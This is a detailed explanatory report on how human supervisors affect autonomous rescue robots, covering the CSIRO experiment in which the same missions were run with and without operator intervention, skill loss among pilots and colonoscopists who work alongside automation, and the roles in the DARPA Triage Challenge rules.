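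The causal case is stronger for the cave than for the fog. With the radius fixed, a robot could not have planned a way into the cave passage however long it waited. Low expected gain may only have lowered the fog's priority, in which case D01 might have entered it once better options ran out. But if the planner ignored everything below some minimum gain, D01 would never have entered.

The only comparison without a human is a run in DARPA's simulator, where MARBLE's software explored a virtual copy of the course unaided. The simulated robots covered about as much of the urban section as the real ones did, but substantially less of the tunnel and cave sections. This gives some support to Biggie and Heckman's argument, because the gap appeared in the two sections where the supervisor had opened the way. If the simulator had made everything harder, coverage of the urban section should have been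 lower too.

Still, this compares one real run with one simulated run. The planner samples possible routes at random, so two unaided runs could differ, and a simulator may not represent fog or a tight passage accurately. MARBLE's supervisor also had a better connection than the team had expected. With a worse connection, the incidents in the cave and the fog might have ended the same way as the one on the stairs.

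The log gives good evidence that a person can recognise when a cautious setting no longer makes sense. To measure how much that ability helps, researchers need to repeat the same missions with and without letting the supervisor intervene, as a later CSIRO experiment did.

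## The CSIRO experiment: the same missions with and without the power to intervene

MARBLE's log covers a single run, so nobody can say for certain what its robots would have found if the supervisor had not intervened. Engineers at CSIRO, whose team had tied for the top score in the same contest, later tested this question. With colleagues at Monash University, they laid out small search courses at a CSIRO site in Brisbane and ran each mission twice with the same operator, who could direct the robots at any time in the first run but could only watch them and confirm what they found in the second.

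Robinson and colleagues published the work in ACM Transactions on Human-Robot Interaction in 2025. Their 2022 preprint lists every find in every mission, with the time a robot detected the object and usually the times the operator looked at the report and submitted it. These lists don't always agree with the preprint's totals.

### Four earlier runs in a cave

The researchers first looked back at four one-hour runs from 2020. DARPA had cancelled its cave round because of the pandemic, so the team staged its own in caves at Chillagoe, in northern Queensland. CSIRO's *exploring qld caves autonomously with our robot fleet* describes a fleet of three tracked robots and two drones.

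The team scored four points in each run, or 16 of a possible 44. Ground robots detected 14 of the 16 objects, and the operator worked out the other two from the map. Over the four hours, the operator spent 8.65 minutes (3.6% of the time) driving robots by remote control, mostly to send them into new areas. Robinson and colleagues credit this redirection with two extra detections. Because the operator had steered so little, the researchers wondered whether the robots needed it at all.

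The analysis counts the benefits of intervening but not the damage. In an interview for the later experiment, an operator recalled a cave run in which he and a colleague lost confidence in the software, took over, and made the robots roll over, damaging the hardware. He probably meant the Chillagoe tests, whose rollovers the previous section described.

Navinda Kottege, who worked on the team, told CSIRO that drivers are at a disadvantage in caves. In a building, people can fill the gaps in a poor picture by assuming that floors are flat and walls vertical, but caves lack that regularity. Some ledges also caused trouble because they were too soft to bear a robot's weight, and the engineers planned to make the software more cautious there too. Still, these takeovers completed the first four steps of an intervention and failed at the fifth, because the command reached the robot but made its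 behaviour worse.

### Two operators, three courses and twelve missions

The experiment ran for three days, with four 30-minute missions a day. Every day the team rearranged the course with fencing, barriers and barrels to create new corridors and dead ends. The terrain included rocks, ramps, stairs and a playground. Each course held 16 objects, including one mannequin. Two tracked robots and one four-legged Spot searched for them, with a second Spot in Missions 3 and 4.

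Two men supervised all the missions. Each had been lead operator for about 50 earlier runs and had assisted in another 50. Every day each man first did a mission in which he could drive the robots, set waypoints or change their priorities. He then repeated it on the same course, with the objects in the same places, but could do none of these things. If a robot got stuck, he had to leave it there, even when he knew what would free it.

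In both kinds of mission, the operator reviewed the robots' reports and submitted the ones he believed, because the detectors produced many false alarms. Reports earned points under the same rule as in the contest. A safety observer also walked behind each robot with an emergency stop, to use if the robot was about to damage itself or a building, or hurt someone. A robot stopped this way stayed out of the rest of the run. In the second condition, the robots moved with full autonomy, but people still checked their finds and could stop them to prevent a serious accident.

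### How the robots chose where to go

Unsupervised robots could divide up a course because they shared a map and bid against each other for tasks. *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* (2021), an earlier description of the system, explains that giving every robot the same sensing and a copy of the shared map helps it keep working when it loses contact with the others. Kottege and colleagues set out the rule for bidding. In simplified form, a task is worth

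*value* = *c* × λ^*τ*

Here *c* is the task's reward, *τ* is the time until the robot would finish it, and λ is a number slightly below 1, so tasks that would be finished later are worth less. The robots look for the division of tasks with the highest total value. A penalty for sharing a route back to the base encourages them to spread out.

When all unexplored areas carry equal rewards, a robot tends to go to the nearest one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that λ is 0.99 per second. A small nook that the robot would finish in 10 seconds is worth 0.90*c*, and an unexplored corridor that would take 60 seconds is worth 0.55*c*, so the robot goes to the nook. If the operator's priority doubles the reward for the corridor, the corridor is worth 1.09*c* and the robot goes there first. Without that instruction, the robot will probably still reach the corridor later, but it may run out of time.

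The operators noticed this behaviour. After Mission 8, one of them said that two robots had been distracted by small corners and that he could have sent them on more quickly. After Mission 10, the other complained that a robot kept working through leftover patches while a large part of the course was still unexplored.

In the missions where operators could intervene, they mostly did so by setting priorities and assigning tasks. The robots spent 70% of mission time under this directed autonomy and 12% exploring without direction. Much of the rest was presumably time before launch, when the emergency stop was still on. Directing robots this way takes so little attention that one operator described his involvement in Mission 11 as "very minimal".

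By any of the preprint's figures, the operators drove robots remotely for less than a tenth of the mission and left the driving to the software for the rest. The figures themselves are inconsistent. The preprint reports an average of 2 minutes and 3 seconds of remote driving per mission and gives this as 7.6% of mission time, although it is 6.8% of half an hour. Elsewhere it gives 1.25%. The lower figure may be a share of the robots' combined time rather than the operator's, since the other robots kept working while he drove one of them, but that share should be about 2%.

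### What the operators' steering added

According to the preprint, the teams found 90 of 96 objects when the operator could steer and 81 when he could only watch. Its mission lists also add up to 90 for the first condition, but to 79 for the second.

| Missions | Could steer | Could only watch | What separated the two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 15 | 15 | The steered team detected its last object almost nine minutes sooner |
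| 3 and 4 | 16 | 13 | The unsteered robots were ahead at first, then found nothing after minute 14 |
| 5 and 6 | 14 | 7 | A narrowed passage held up the unsteered robots |
| 7 and 8 | 14 | 14 | The unsteered team found two more objects too late to count |
| 9 and 10 | 15 | 14 | Each team missed something that the other found |
| 11 and 12 | 16 | 16 | The unsteered team finished almost four minutes sooner |
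| Total | 90 | 79 | |

The missing two are the late finds in Mission 8. A robot detected a rope 31 seconds before the end, but the operator did not open the report until time had run out, and another robot detected a helmet after the deadline. According to the preprint's text, neither scored, yet the total reaches 81 only if both are counted. The 16 finds in Mission 11 also include a helmet that a robot detected 37 seconds before the end, for which the list gives no time of review or submission. Depending on how these cases are counted, steering added between nine and eleven objects.

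Seven of those objects came from Missions 5 and 6. The team had added an obstacle that left only a narrow gap into part of the course. The robots in Mission 6 found six objects in the first twelve and a half minutes and then nothing until minute 25. According to the operator, one robot got past the obstacle but stopped exploring because the software had generated no task on the far side. He thought driving it a little further, or setting a couple of waypoints, would have been enough. The obstacle may not explain the whole shortfall, since a safety observer also stopped one of the tracked robots with about seven minutes left, after it started pulling on temporary fencing.

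Missions 7 and 8 took place on the same course that day, with the other operator. In Mission 8, the unsteered robots found 14 objects within the half-hour, twice as many as in Mission 6. They also got through a door that had taken their operator a lot of manual work in Mission 7, and he suspected that he would have done more damage by taking over. Two unsteered runs on the same course differed by seven objects, as much as the largest gap between a steered run and its unsteered counterpart, so chance could account for a good part of the result.

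Without Missions 5 and 6, the totals are 76 and 72 out of 80. The steered team did better in three of the six pairs and tied in the other three. If steering made no difference, all three untied pairs would still favour the same condition one time in four. The effect could still be real, because an operator can fix the kind of trouble that occurred in Mission 6, and in Mission 5 an operator did get his robots into that part of the course. But twelve missions are too few to estimate reliably how many extra finds a supervisor adds.

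A few of the extra finds did not come from steering the robots. When the operators could only watch, they also weren't allowed to correct a report that named the wrong object or put it in the wrong place. In Mission 1 the operator scored at least one point by correcting a location. In Mission 4 the operator saw an object in a picture that the software had missed, but he couldn't report it. The experiment therefore removed both the power to steer and the power to correct reports, so part of the gap comes from a person's ability to interpret images, which a supervisor can use without controlling the robots.

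*A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams* (2025) proposes the hypothesis that a team can do well in easy surroundings, or with capable robots, even if its operator knows very little about what is going on, but needs a well-informed operator when the surroundings are difficult or the robots are less capable. Because conditions can change during a mission, the awareness the operator needs can change too. This is a plausible explanation for the differences between the pairs, and the CSIRO missions fit it fairly well. Both teams in Missions 11 and 12 found everything, while in Mission 6 one narrow gap was enough for the operator's absence to worsen the team's result. However, a real supervisor doesn't know beforehand which kind of mission she will face.

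### Sooner to detect, slower to report

Steering helped the robots to detect things sooner and travel further, but it delayed what the operators did with the robots' reports.

| Measure | Could steer | Could only watch |
|---|---|---|
| Ground covered, all missions | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² |
| Distance travelled, all robots | 9,455 m | 8,324 m |
| Average time to first detection | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |
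| Average time from detection to the operator's review | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| Average time from review to submission | 1 min 41 s | 31 s |

The steered runs covered 11% more ground and 14% more distance than the unsteered runs. The preprint's percentages are slightly lower because they compare each difference with the average of the two conditions. The coverage curves for most pairs ended close together, so Missions 5 and 6 presumably account for much of the gain in coverage as well.

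The delays were partly due to divided attention. One operator said after Mission 7 that "as soon as you have to grab the joystick, you can't do anything else". The list for that mission supports his account. A robot detected a drill just before minute 12. The operator looked at the report almost six minutes later and submitted it more than nine minutes after that, with less than three minutes left in the mission. In the meantime, his Spot had fallen, and he had started driving another robot by hand because he was worried about the time.

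For a rescue crew, the reports on the mannequins matter most. Averaged over the six missions of each kind, a robot detected the mannequin after 3 minutes and 12 seconds when the operator could steer, and after 4 minutes and 7 seconds when he could not. But the operators looked at the report after 6 minutes and 13 seconds in the steered missions and 5 minutes and 56 seconds in the others, so the steered teams' lead of nearly a minute had disappeared by then. Mission 1 strongly affected these averages, because a robot detected the mannequin within 43 seconds and the operator took more than ten minutes to open the report. In the other five pairs, the steered teams kept a lead of about half a minute.

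Attention isn't the only explanation for the delays. The operators always did the watching run second, so they had seen the same objects in the same places about an hour earlier and could recognise a true report faster. They also had less to do with each report, since they could not correct it. Robinson and colleagues add that nobody had asked the operators to review reports as fast as possible. The difference of more than a minute between review and submission is therefore probably larger than the delay caused by steering alone. Operators were not always quick even when they only had to watch. After Mission 12, one admitted that he had left some reports until very late because he was "distracted by robots doing cool things".

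On a standard workload questionnaire, the operators also rated mental, physical and time demands and their own effort significantly higher when they could intervene. Their ratings of their own performance did not differ significantly. One operator found watching without being able to intervene less stressful, because he couldn't make a bad decision, but more frustrating, because he wanted to help.

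Robinson and colleagues suggest that a supervisor might control fewer robots, or give up control tasks to respond faster. The limit of one supervisor came from DARPA's contest, so in a real rescue a second person could more simply check the reports while the first directs the robots. The experiment did not test this, and the two would have to keep each other informed, but it would directly address the conflict seen in these timings.

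### Learning to leave the robots alone

The researchers interviewed the operator for about ten minutes after each mission. Both operators said that watching the robots work unaided had raised their opinion of them. After Mission 10, one found them "more capable than I gave them credit for". After Mission 8, the other concluded that he should "just leave them be, unless there's a clear-cut reason" to intervene. He thought that intervening would have saved a little time, and that the robots got to most places in the end.

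Both men already had about 100 hours of experience with the system, yet a few half-hour runs still changed their minds. During ordinary missions they had rarely found out what would have happened if they had not intervened, because an operator who drives a hesitating robot through a doorway never learns whether it would have managed by itself. Watching without being able to act showed them, and one of them recommended the exercise for training new operators.

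It matters which runs a trainee sees, though. Mission 12, in which the robots found everything, most impressed the operator who wanted to use the method for training. His colleague had watched Mission 6 and came away thinking that some tight passages did need an operator. Someone who learned only from the successful runs would have good reasons to trust the robots but little idea of what a mission looks like when that trust is misplaced. A training course would also need to include runs like Mission 6, where the robots found nothing for more than twelve minutes.

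The evidence that intervention fell also comes from what the operators said they would do, and the preprint does not compare how often they stepped in before and after watching. Their reasons for stepping in weren't always about the robots. The operator in Mission 5 said he had been in a worse mood than the day before and had felt a stronger urge to intervene, though he couldn't tell whether his mood or the harder course was responsible. Steering appeared to help most in that mission.

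The operators came to trust the robots faster than they came to understand them. In Mission 8 the operator wrongly thought that the robots had chosen routes that would leave them too little time to cover the course. In Mission 10 the other operator watched a robot keep returning to open ground outdoors, which its software treated as a huge unexplored area. Both are problems of projection, the part of situation awareness that deals with what will happen next. An operator who cannot predict what a robot will do has trouble deciding whether to interrupt it, however much he trusts it.

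The operators' new rule, to hold back unless something is clearly wrong, would have provided much of the benefit of steering. A supervisor has plenty of time to notice a robot that stops exploring for ten minutes. But the rule depends on faults being visible. After Mission 11, an operator said he couldn't have known about a motor fault until he got round to that robot and saw it hadn't moved, and he wanted the system to alert him. The simulated searches described earlier showed how much time unnoticed faults can waste. A supervisor who has decided to interfere less may also check on the robots less often.

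### Safety staff and a ready-made radio network

Robinson and colleagues counted two safety events in the steered runs and three in the unsteered runs. In the steered runs, an observer stopped a robot that was trying to climb a steep ramp, and a Spot fell into a ditch. In the unsteered runs, one robot drove into equipment, another pulled on the fencing, and a Spot fell over. The researchers counted this last event even though nobody pressed the stop. The operator believed he might have prevented the fall by steering the Spot away from the grass.

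One more event in the steered runs would have made the two conditions equal, so the difference means very little. The preprint also gives the rates as one event per 563 minutes of robot time with steering and one per 371 without. Both intervals appear to be about twice too long, because they match the combined robot time of both conditions. Using each condition's own time, they are roughly 278 and 181 minutes.

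More importantly, the operators weren't really responsible for safety. After Mission 2, one said he did not concentrate much on it because he knew people were watching the robots. Using observers was a sensible way to protect expensive machines and anyone near them, but a robot in a real collapsed building has no observer walking two metres behind it. The experiment is therefore a much better test of whether a supervisor can improve a search than of whether she can prevent harm. A meaningful override has to leave people safer, and no mission put a person in danger that only the operator could avert.

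The radio network was also better than a rescue crew could expect, because the researchers put the relays in place before the experiment. In the contest, CSIRO had relied on the supervisor to decide where the robots should drop them. The team had written software to do this automatically but never used it in competition, because a badly placed relay could block a narrow tunnel. The relays already in place gave the unsteered robots a network to send their finds through, which they would otherwise have lacked, and gave the operators who could steer a usable link across most of the course. If the team had needed to build the network during the mission, the supervisor would have had one more essential job but might have lost the ability to drive a robot out of trouble at the far end.

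The choice of operators also limits the results. The two men knew the robots well, had trained at a similar site and belonged to the team that set up the experiment. A firefighter with a week's training would probably steer less effectively and might more often misjudge when to leave the robots alone. If such supervisors follow the experts' advice to avoid intervening, they will have to handle the rare difficult passage without the hundred or so practice runs that taught the experts how.

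## Loss of skill in people who mostly watch

If a robot does most of its own driving, its supervisor gets little practice on the job. People usually call this danger "deskilling", but the word covers three problems with different causes and remedies.

If a robot stops halfway up a damaged staircase and its supervisor has to drive it down, she may fail because she never learned to drive it or because she lost the skill through disuse. Or she may drive as well as ever but not know how the robot is standing or why it stopped, because she has only been watching. This last failure is called the out-of-the-loop problem. The three failures look the same to an observer, but a driving test and some extra time would distinguish them.

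| Problem | Result of a driving test | Effect of ten quiet minutes to study the situation | What she needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned | She has never passed one | Small | Initial training |
| Lost the skill | She passed after training and fails now | Small | Refresher practice |
| Kept the skill, lacks awareness | She passes | Large | Earlier warning, a better display, practice at taking over |

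She can have more than one of these problems at once. Showing that a skill has faded also takes stronger evidence than showing that it is missing, because researchers need to test the same people twice, or at least compare them with similar people who kept driving.

### Novices and experts watching the same robot

The most recent experiment on rescue robots mainly concerns people who never learned the skill. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 staff and doctoral students at CSIRO and Monash University to watch a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels. Eleven were novices, 11 knew something about robotics but not this simulator, and five were experienced. The simulator replayed a recording, so everyone saw the robot make the same mistakes. Each tunnel included a planned failure, such as getting stuck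 in a narrow passage. Participants could intervene once per tunnel by placing a waypoint, which ended the run. The researchers later simulated what the robot would have done next.

Novices intervened significantly earlier than the intermediate and expert groups. They reacted to obvious signs, such as a robot standing still near a wall, while more experienced people gave it time to free itself. After novices intervened, the robot did not cover significantly more area than when left alone, but it did after the other groups intervened. Experts tended to point the robot away from trouble, while in one tunnel the novices and the intermediate group sent it into the narrow passage. Novices completed the noticing and deciding steps of an intervention quickly, but their commands often failed to improve the robot's behaviour.

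In the third tunnel, the unaided robot did better than the robots people had helped. The planned mistake came near the end, when the robot chose a long tunnel it had already covered instead of a short unexplored one. Only a few participants recognised and corrected the mistake.

The novices' confidence didn't match their results. They rated their confidence in their interventions at 7.0 on average on a scale of 1 to 10, against 6.8 for the experts and 4.2 for the intermediate group, although eight of the 27 people didn't give complete ratings. A supervisor's own opinion is therefore a poor guide to whether she needs more training.

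These differences are less certain than the reported significance levels imply. The analysis appears to count each person's four runs as if they came from four different people, and only five participants were experts. Participants did not drive the robot, so the study is about judging when and where to redirect it, not about handling it on a staircase. Each person took part in only one session, so the study cannot show whether anyone's skill had faded.

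Operators who never learn to drive without assistance may become more common. Fraunhofer FKIE's *Autonomous CBRNE mapping and manipulation with exploratory robots*, which describes robots for chemical, nuclear and similar hazards, notes that operating a gripper arm remotely used to require lengthy training, and that AI software is changing this. A shorter course helps a fire brigade that has little time for training. But if the brigade shortens the course by dropping unassisted driving, its operators won't have learned the skill they need when the assistance fails.

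### Training at Germany's nuclear emergency service

The German nuclear industry set up Kerntechnische Hilfsdienst GmbH (KHG), in Karlsruhe, to keep robots and crews ready for a nuclear accident. KHG trains its robot operators and holds field exercises in which they carry out set tasks under set protocols. This training is much closer to real emergency work than an experiment with students at a laptop.

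Researchers who documented one of these exercises concluded that performance suffered mainly because of the demands on the operators' thinking and attention. The operators were trained, so a lack of training can't be the main explanation. The finding suggests a problem with awareness, although an overloaded operator has too much to follow, while someone who only watches may have too little. In either case, more practice at the controls would help only if it made driving less demanding. The researchers also called for robust, reliable and easy-to-use robots, and noted that emergency organisations are often sceptical about autonomy.

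None of the exercises, competitions or studies described so far, including the one by Jiang and colleagues, followed rescue robot operators over time as their robots became more autonomous, so they don't directly measure whether greater autonomy erodes operators' skill. The best measured cases of skill loss come from airline cockpits and hospitals.

### What airline pilots forget

In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped their flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' hand-eye skills, such as scanning the instruments and moving the controls, held up surprisingly well. But they had become significantly worse at cognitive tasks, including remembering procedures, tracking the aircraft's position and recognising that something was abnormal.

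Airline pilots fly regularly, but automation does much of the flying. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) examined whether the same pattern appears in people who are busy supervising. They tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a NASA simulator. The pilots flew with the autopilot, by hand with a display that showed which control movements to make, and by hand without that display. All 16 had originally trained to fly without either aid, but only two said they still practised this at least sometimes.

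The pilots' manual flying skills held up reasonably well. During the arrival, pilots missed an assigned altitude by more than 300 feet on 5 of 48 occasions in each hand-flown condition, and on 1 of 48 with the autopilot. They missed an assigned speed on 11 and 7 occasions in the two hand-flown conditions, and on 4 with the autopilot. None of these differences was statistically significant, but a moderate decline could easily go undetected in a sample of 16 pilots. In the busier phase after an abandoned landing, pilots missed 38% of assigned speeds in one of the hand-flown conditions.

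Across the cognitive tasks of navigation and failure recognition, the pilots had more frequent and more serious problems than in hand-flying. To test failure recognition, the researchers switched off the system that warns of instrument failures, without telling the pilots, and then caused three failures. For navigation, the pilots had to use radio beacons without the flight computer, which all of them had once learned to do but none still practised. Fifteen of the 16 could still tune in a beacon, but the group missed 5 of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of 4,686 feet. When they hand-flew an arrival that the computer had planned, their average misses were under 1,000 feet. The larger errors look more like forgotten steps than imprecise flying.

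About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, 12% when they flew by hand with the display, and 7% when they flew by hand without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was working tended to do worse on the cognitive tasks. Casner and colleagues therefore think that keeping these skills may depend on how actively a pilot supervises. If they are right, a supervisor who predicts the robot's next turn and checks whether it happens is practising part of her job even though she isn't driving. But it could also be that less able pilots pay less attention, and nobody had tested the same pilots before they got used to automation.

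The 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 shows how easily skill loss can be confused with other causes. The autopilot returned control to the crew after detecting faulty speed readings, and the aircraft stalled over the Atlantic. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* presents the accident as a case of skill degradation. But the accident report it quotes lists "the absence of any training, at high altitude, in manual aeroplane handling" as a contributing cause, which describes a skill the crew had never learned. The sudden handover also left the crew little time to understand the situation, which is an awareness problem. Neither the missing training nor the lack of time is evidence that the crew had lost a skill through disuse.

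### Colonoscopies before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. A doctor using it is like a supervisor who watches robot video while a detector flags possible victims.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025) compared unassisted colonoscopies at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after AI software was introduced. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the software was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, on days when it was off. This is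 a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

A Norwegian trial reached a different result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so the rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

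| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (while using AI on other days) |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (after its removal) |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (after its removal) |

In Norway, neither group's rate without AI changed significantly from the first phase to the last. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because researchers measured the Polish doctors' unassisted work while the doctors were still using AI on other days. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have relied much on the software, since it didn't improve their results. The Norwegian trial also doesn't rule out a modest loss. For the experienced doctors, its confidence interval runs from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise, while the adjusted Polish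 estimate was a 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma.

Critics of the Polish study have questioned whether AI caused the fall. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, warns that other factors might have influenced the findings. Budzyń and colleagues identify a serious one, the suspension of Poland's colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. This let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Either a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could lower the detection rate. Doctors also found adenomas in a smaller share of examinations with the software on than before it was introduced, though the difference was not statistically significant. A change in patients or workload would explain both falls, but so would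 a loss of skill that the software only partly made up for.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter to the journal, accept the effect but call it "skill reallocation". Doctors with a reliable detector may stop checking every frame and put the effort into exposing the whole bowel lining or deciding what to do about a growth. They think this becomes dangerous only when institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the automation is absent or wrong. In a reply printed with the letter, the Polish team described its own study as designed to generate hypotheses. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only this one study.

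If the Polish effect is real, it may not be a loss of skill in the strict sense. Doctors with almost three decades of practice are unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like in three months, especially when they did nearly half of their examinations in that time without AI. The researchers suggest that people who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it, and they cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI was on. That describes a habit of waiting for the software's marker, which fits the Norwegian finding that rates returned to near their starting point once the software was permanently removed.

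For beginners, the evidence is mildly encouraging. The inexperienced Norwegians did no worse after the software was removed than before, although they were also gaining experience throughout. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors trained with AI did better in later examinations than doctors trained conventionally. The study included only six doctors, so it shows little more than that people can learn while a machine helps them.

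### What carries over to rescue robots

Rescue operators will probably lose skills in partly the same way as pilots. Keeping track of where the robot is and working out why it has stopped are the kinds of task that pilots forgot. But pilots kept their hand-eye skills because they had learned them thoroughly, and few rescue workers will ever get close to 18,000 hours with a robot. Driving by a delayed picture from a camera near the floor also takes a good deal of thought about where the tracks are. Rescue operators may therefore lose their driving skills faster than pilots lose their flying skills.

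The colonoscopy results apply to searching video. MARBLE's supervisor spotted several objects that the robots' software had missed. A supervisor who has learned to wait for the detector's marker would be less likely to spot such objects, even if she drives the robots perfectly.

The biggest difference between rescue robot operators and pilots or colonoscopists is that pilots and colonoscopists work nearly every day. Rescue robots may sit in storage for months, and their operators' skills fade whether or not the robots are autonomous. Even at Fukushima, more than four months passed between Quince's last mission and its successors' first, longer than the gap after which the pilots of 1971 had lost cognitive skills. (Crews in Ukraine are an exception, with thousands of missions a month.) Researchers who simply compared operators before and after their robots became more autonomous would therefore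 blame the software for forgetting that would have happened anyway. They would need a second group that kept driving by hand and deployed just as rarely.

The training schedule may often matter more than the robot for keeping operators in practice. As a rough illustration with invented numbers, suppose a team deploys four times a year for two hours each time. An operator would get 6.4 hours of driving a year from real missions with a robot that people drive 80% of the time, but 0.8 hours with one that people drive 10% of the time. An hour of training every two months would replace the lost 5.6 hours. If the team deployed every day, no realistic training schedule could make up the difference.

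### Which kinds of practice work

Scheduled manual driving is the most common proposal. The international airline association recommends regular manual flying, and *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* describes several alerts in which the US aviation regulator told operators to maintain pilots' manual skills. Two of the letters about the Polish study propose planned periods with the AI off. These recommendations rest more on plausible reasoning than on trials. Casner and colleagues found no significant link between recent practice and hand-flying performance during the arrival or the approach. After AI was introduced, the Polish doctors still did 47% of their examinations without it, so if they did get worse, this regular unaided work did not prevent it.

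Driving the robot round a car park for an hour refreshes the skills that last longest. Casner and colleagues' results suggest spending that time instead on finding the robot's position with the map switched off, or on diagnosing a fault that triggers no alarm.

Simulators make such practice affordable. Army Technology quotes a developer of simulators for bomb-disposal robots, who says that a squad in the field normally has only one robot and can't risk breaking it in training. He has a product to sell, but he concedes that a real robot puts far more psychological pressure on its driver. The evidence that people improve is good but limited. In *Assessment of the mental workload of trainee pilots of remotely operated aircraft*, trainees needed 253 seconds for a simulated flying task on the first day and 136 on the fourth, when they were faster than experienced pilots, who had averaged 179.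 The trainees can't have become better pilots than the experienced group in four days, and had presumably got good at this particular task. A rescue team would want to know how long the improvement lasted and whether it helped with a real aircraft, but the figures don't show either.

Takeover drills address awareness. The trainee watches an automated run until the robot fails at a moment she can't predict, and she has to work out what is happening before she acts. *Leans Illusion in Hexapod Simulator Facilitates Erroneous Responses to Artificial Horizon* cites an analysis in which over 60% of the investigated aircraft accidents involved errors in manual handling, often together with a transition from automated control. It therefore makes sense to rehearse the handover, because someone who practises only driving always starts with an up-to-date picture of the situation. No experiment described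 here tested such drills with rescue robots. The drills could also teach people to expect a failure every few minutes and to grab the controls too soon, as the novices did. Some should therefore end with the robot freeing itself, so that waiting is sometimes the right answer.

Proficiency tests teach operators little, but they help identify who needs training. Aviation rules already combine a test with a time limit. According to Casner and colleagues, US pilots may go almost two years without flying and still fly by sight without passengers, but only six months if they want to fly on instruments, which takes more cognitive skill. van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately. The same would make sense for robots, because a combined score could hide a driver who has become helpless without the software. Robot teams can't simply copy the six-month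 limit, since it comes from a different skill in people with far more practice. A team could find its own limit cheaply by testing its operators one, three and six months after training. Those tests would also provide the measurements over time that are missing today.

### Practising on a real mission

Real missions are the most realistic practice, but the automatic mode may be safer on most of them, as CSIRO's rollovers in caves suggest. A supervisor who drives by hand to stay in practice therefore exposes the current casualty to a risk in order to benefit later ones.

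In another invented example, driving by hand adds 2 percentage points to the chance of losing the robot. Supervisors have to take over on one mission in 20, and regular practice raises their success rate from 50% to 70%. The practice then gains 1 percentage point per mission (0.05 × 0.20) and loses 2, so it isn't worth it. If supervisors had to take over on one mission in five, the gain would be 4 points and the practice would be worthwhile. Better robots make takeovers rarer, which weakens the case for practising on missions just as people lose the most practice. In either case, a training ground offers much of the same benefit and puts no casualty at risk. Practising on a mission might still make sense where little is at stake, such as on the drive home through an area the team has already searched, as long as a stranded robot wouldn't block anyone's way.

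The automatic mode also isn't always the safer one. Sometimes a robot can get further only if someone drives it manually, as at MARBLE's narrow cave passage. Whether the supervisor should do so depends partly on their current driving skill, which few people can judge in themselves. A team that tests its operators could settle this in advance by letting anyone who has not passed recently set waypoints and priorities but not use the joystick. This rule would prevent some rollovers, but if the only person on duty were out of practice, a robot that stopped in front of a passable gap would stay there.

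## The DARPA Triage Challenge of 2026: supervising robots that assess casualties

Steering a robot can't correct errors in its software's assessments. This matters in triage, the sorting of casualties by how urgently they need treatment. If a robot wrongly reports that a man under a collapsed porch has no serious injury, giving it a new waypoint won't correct the report. Someone has to doubt the report, but the medics who receive it are relying on the robot because they can't yet see the man themselves.

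DARPA's Triage Challenge, which ran from November 2023 to November 2026, tested robots that assess casualties. Teams sent drones and ground robots into staged disasters in which actors and manikins stood in for the wounded. The robots were not allowed to touch anyone, and ground robots had to stay at least 2 metres away. DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026), whose final version is dated 24 August, set four separate tests, called gates: finding casualties, sorting them quickly, assessing their injuries in detail and measuring vital signs. The four best teams then did runs with real medics, and the top two competed in a championship run.

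The final took place at Disaster City, a rescue training site in College Station, Texas. The University of Maryland's team, RoboScout, won the $1.5 million grand prize on 13 November, ahead of a team from the research organisation Battelle, according to the university's news site (Herschbach, 2026). RoboScout's drones and four-legged robots carry colour and thermal cameras, radar and microphones. Medics see the robots' findings as coloured pins on a tablet map.

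### Control over the robots and control over the findings

The rules allowed people to take over navigation but not triage. In the medic runs, a crew of up to six could operate as many as ten robots.

| Role | Driving | Emergency stop | Casualty findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human supervisor, at most two | Any robot | Yes, and only a supervisor could reset a stop triggered by a safety officer | Could view them in the medic runs, but not change them |
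| Operator of a drone or ground robot | One robot each | Yes | Same |
| Safety officer | Only for safety, such as landing a drone | Yes | Same |
| Medic | No role in the rules | No role in the rules | Received them on a phone or tablet and decided whom to treat |

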